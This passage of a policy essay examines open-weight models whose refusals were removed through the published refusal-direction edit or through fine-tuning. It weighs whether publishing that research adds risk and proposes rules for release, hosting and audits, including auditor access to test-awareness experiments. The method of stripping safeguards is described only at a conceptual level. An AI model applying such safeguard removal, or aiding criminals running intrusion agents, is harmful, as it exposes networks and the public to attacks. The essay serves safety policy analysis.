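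The absence of reported misuse is also weaker evidence of safety for a downloadable model than for a closed one. Anthropic sees the requests sent to Claude, so it can report that people tried to use it to develop weapons. Nobody has such records for downloaded models. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe expects criminals to use privately run models throughout their operations, managing teams of AI agents that break into networks and spread through them. If that happened, investigators would see more or faster attacks but might rarely learn which model was used or whether its refusals had been removed.

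Lambert's first article covered about a month of evidence. That is long enough to rule out the immediate collapse that some of the strongest warnings seemed to predict, but too short to measure a gradual increase in crime.

### Does publishing the research add risk?

The edit behind these modified models came from a published 2024 study of the refusal direction led by Andrew Arditi, who told Stokel-Walker, "I honestly feel a bit torn." In the paper, Arditi and his coauthors called open chat models "defenseless" and said they hoped to contribute to the debate about releasing models responsibly.

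A common argument for publishing such work is that it adds little risk, because fine-tuning already removes safeguards easily. The evidence partly supports this. Arditi and colleagues cite three papers from 2023 that had already used fine-tuning to undo safety training, and later tests by Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed that ordinary refusal training does little to resist it. Someone with the weights, some harmful examples and basic skill in training models could already remove the safeguards without using the refusal direction.

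Arditi and colleagues present their edit as simpler than fine-tuning because it needs no gradient-based optimisation. It may therefore reach people who could not have managed fine-tuning. The edit is also easier to package. Two years later, the method's popular name is a standard tag on the largest site for sharing models, which shows that people prefer the method, or at least like its name.

The argument includes no measure of how many people would have fine-tuned models instead. A count of uncensored models before and after the 2024 paper, sorted by method and model size, would help answer this. The tags in Stokel-Walker's figure are too broad to help.

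The argument also justifies some kinds of publication better than others. Developers need to know why refusal is fragile, and readers of a paper that explains this still need skill to act on it. An automated tool removes much of the need for skill, and a finished model removes nearly all of it. The existence of fine-tuning is a poor excuse for uploading a finished model, because most people who download one could not have made it. Woodward's distinction between what criminals can do themselves and what is available to everyone applies here too.

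Publishing this research has also had benefits. ReFAT, the decoy defence and INSEP all build on the refusal direction, and without the research developers might have kept treating refusal training as a meaningful barrier in open models. On balance, the argument for publishing seems sound for the original finding and for today's models, where fine-tuning is still an easy way to remove refusal. It would be weaker if a developer found a way to block fine-tuning, because a newly published edit might then be the only practical way to remove refusal.

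### Rules for release, hosting and audits

Few rules address this directly. According to Failure First, nobody needs a licence to make a model with its safeguards removed, and hosts have no duty to disclose that they carry one. It also says that the EU's AI Act does not distinguish between an original model and an abliterated derivative. The page is undated and comes from a campaigning research project, so it gives one group's view of the gaps, not a legal survey.

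The most drastic US proposal is a reported ban on domestic use of Chinese open models. It would stop law-abiding companies from using GLM-5.3, including those that use it for defence. It would do little to stop criminals or anyone abroad from using the model, and it couldn't remove existing copies. A ban on releasing American weights would affect different developers and leave Z.ai's models available.

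Staged release is a milder option. Z.ai's two-week delay gave security partners a head start to fix some flaws, but the model then came out under a permissive licence, and others soon removed its refusals. Three days after the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned about open-weight models with cyber skills near the state of the art. Companies with closed models require users to register for the most capable ones. This requirement can stay in place indefinitely, but it holds back a capability only until an open model catches up, which takes about four to seven months on current estimates.

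If governments test future GLM models, as Anthropic has requested, they should measure what a model can do after its refusals are removed and how much removing them costs, since anyone can do this to published weights. Testers can learn very little about the risk of releasing a model from a high refusal rate in the original. If the model has no dangerous abilities even without refusals, its developer could publish the weights with much less concern. Otherwise, the developer can withhold the weights or train a version that never learned the dangerous knowledge. The research on filtering suggested that the second option suits a body of facts better than a general skill, so it may work less well for hacking, which draws on ordinary programming ability.

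Hosting sites could take a modest first step by applying the existing policy consistently and explaining removals. They could also require uploaders to state that they have removed safeguards, and require identity checks for access to the most capable modified models. A click-through agreement, like the one on the remaining GLM-5.3 copy, doesn't identify users or keep anyone out. Stricter rules on one site would push some uploaders elsewhere but would still reduce casual access, the part of the problem Woodward emphasises.

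Other commentators would focus on defence. A column in Lawfare calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and urges governments to prepare for a world in which anyone can run a model like Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. That advice is sensible whether or not governments also restrict releases, because existing weights will stay in circulation. It suits cyberattacks better than some other dangers, such as new pathogens, because a software company can patch a flaw in days and there is no equivalent fix for the human body.

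Outside auditors have the opposite problem, since they have the most need to edit closed models but usually can't. If a rule gave them access only through a chat window, they couldn't use the methods described earlier, such as honesty steering and the suppression of test awareness. The rule would need to specify that auditors can read and edit activations and rerun the developer's tests. It could require them to work on the developer's machines so that the weights stay there. Auditors could then run the missing test-awareness experiment on Mythos 5.2 instead of relying on Anthropic to run it and publish the result.
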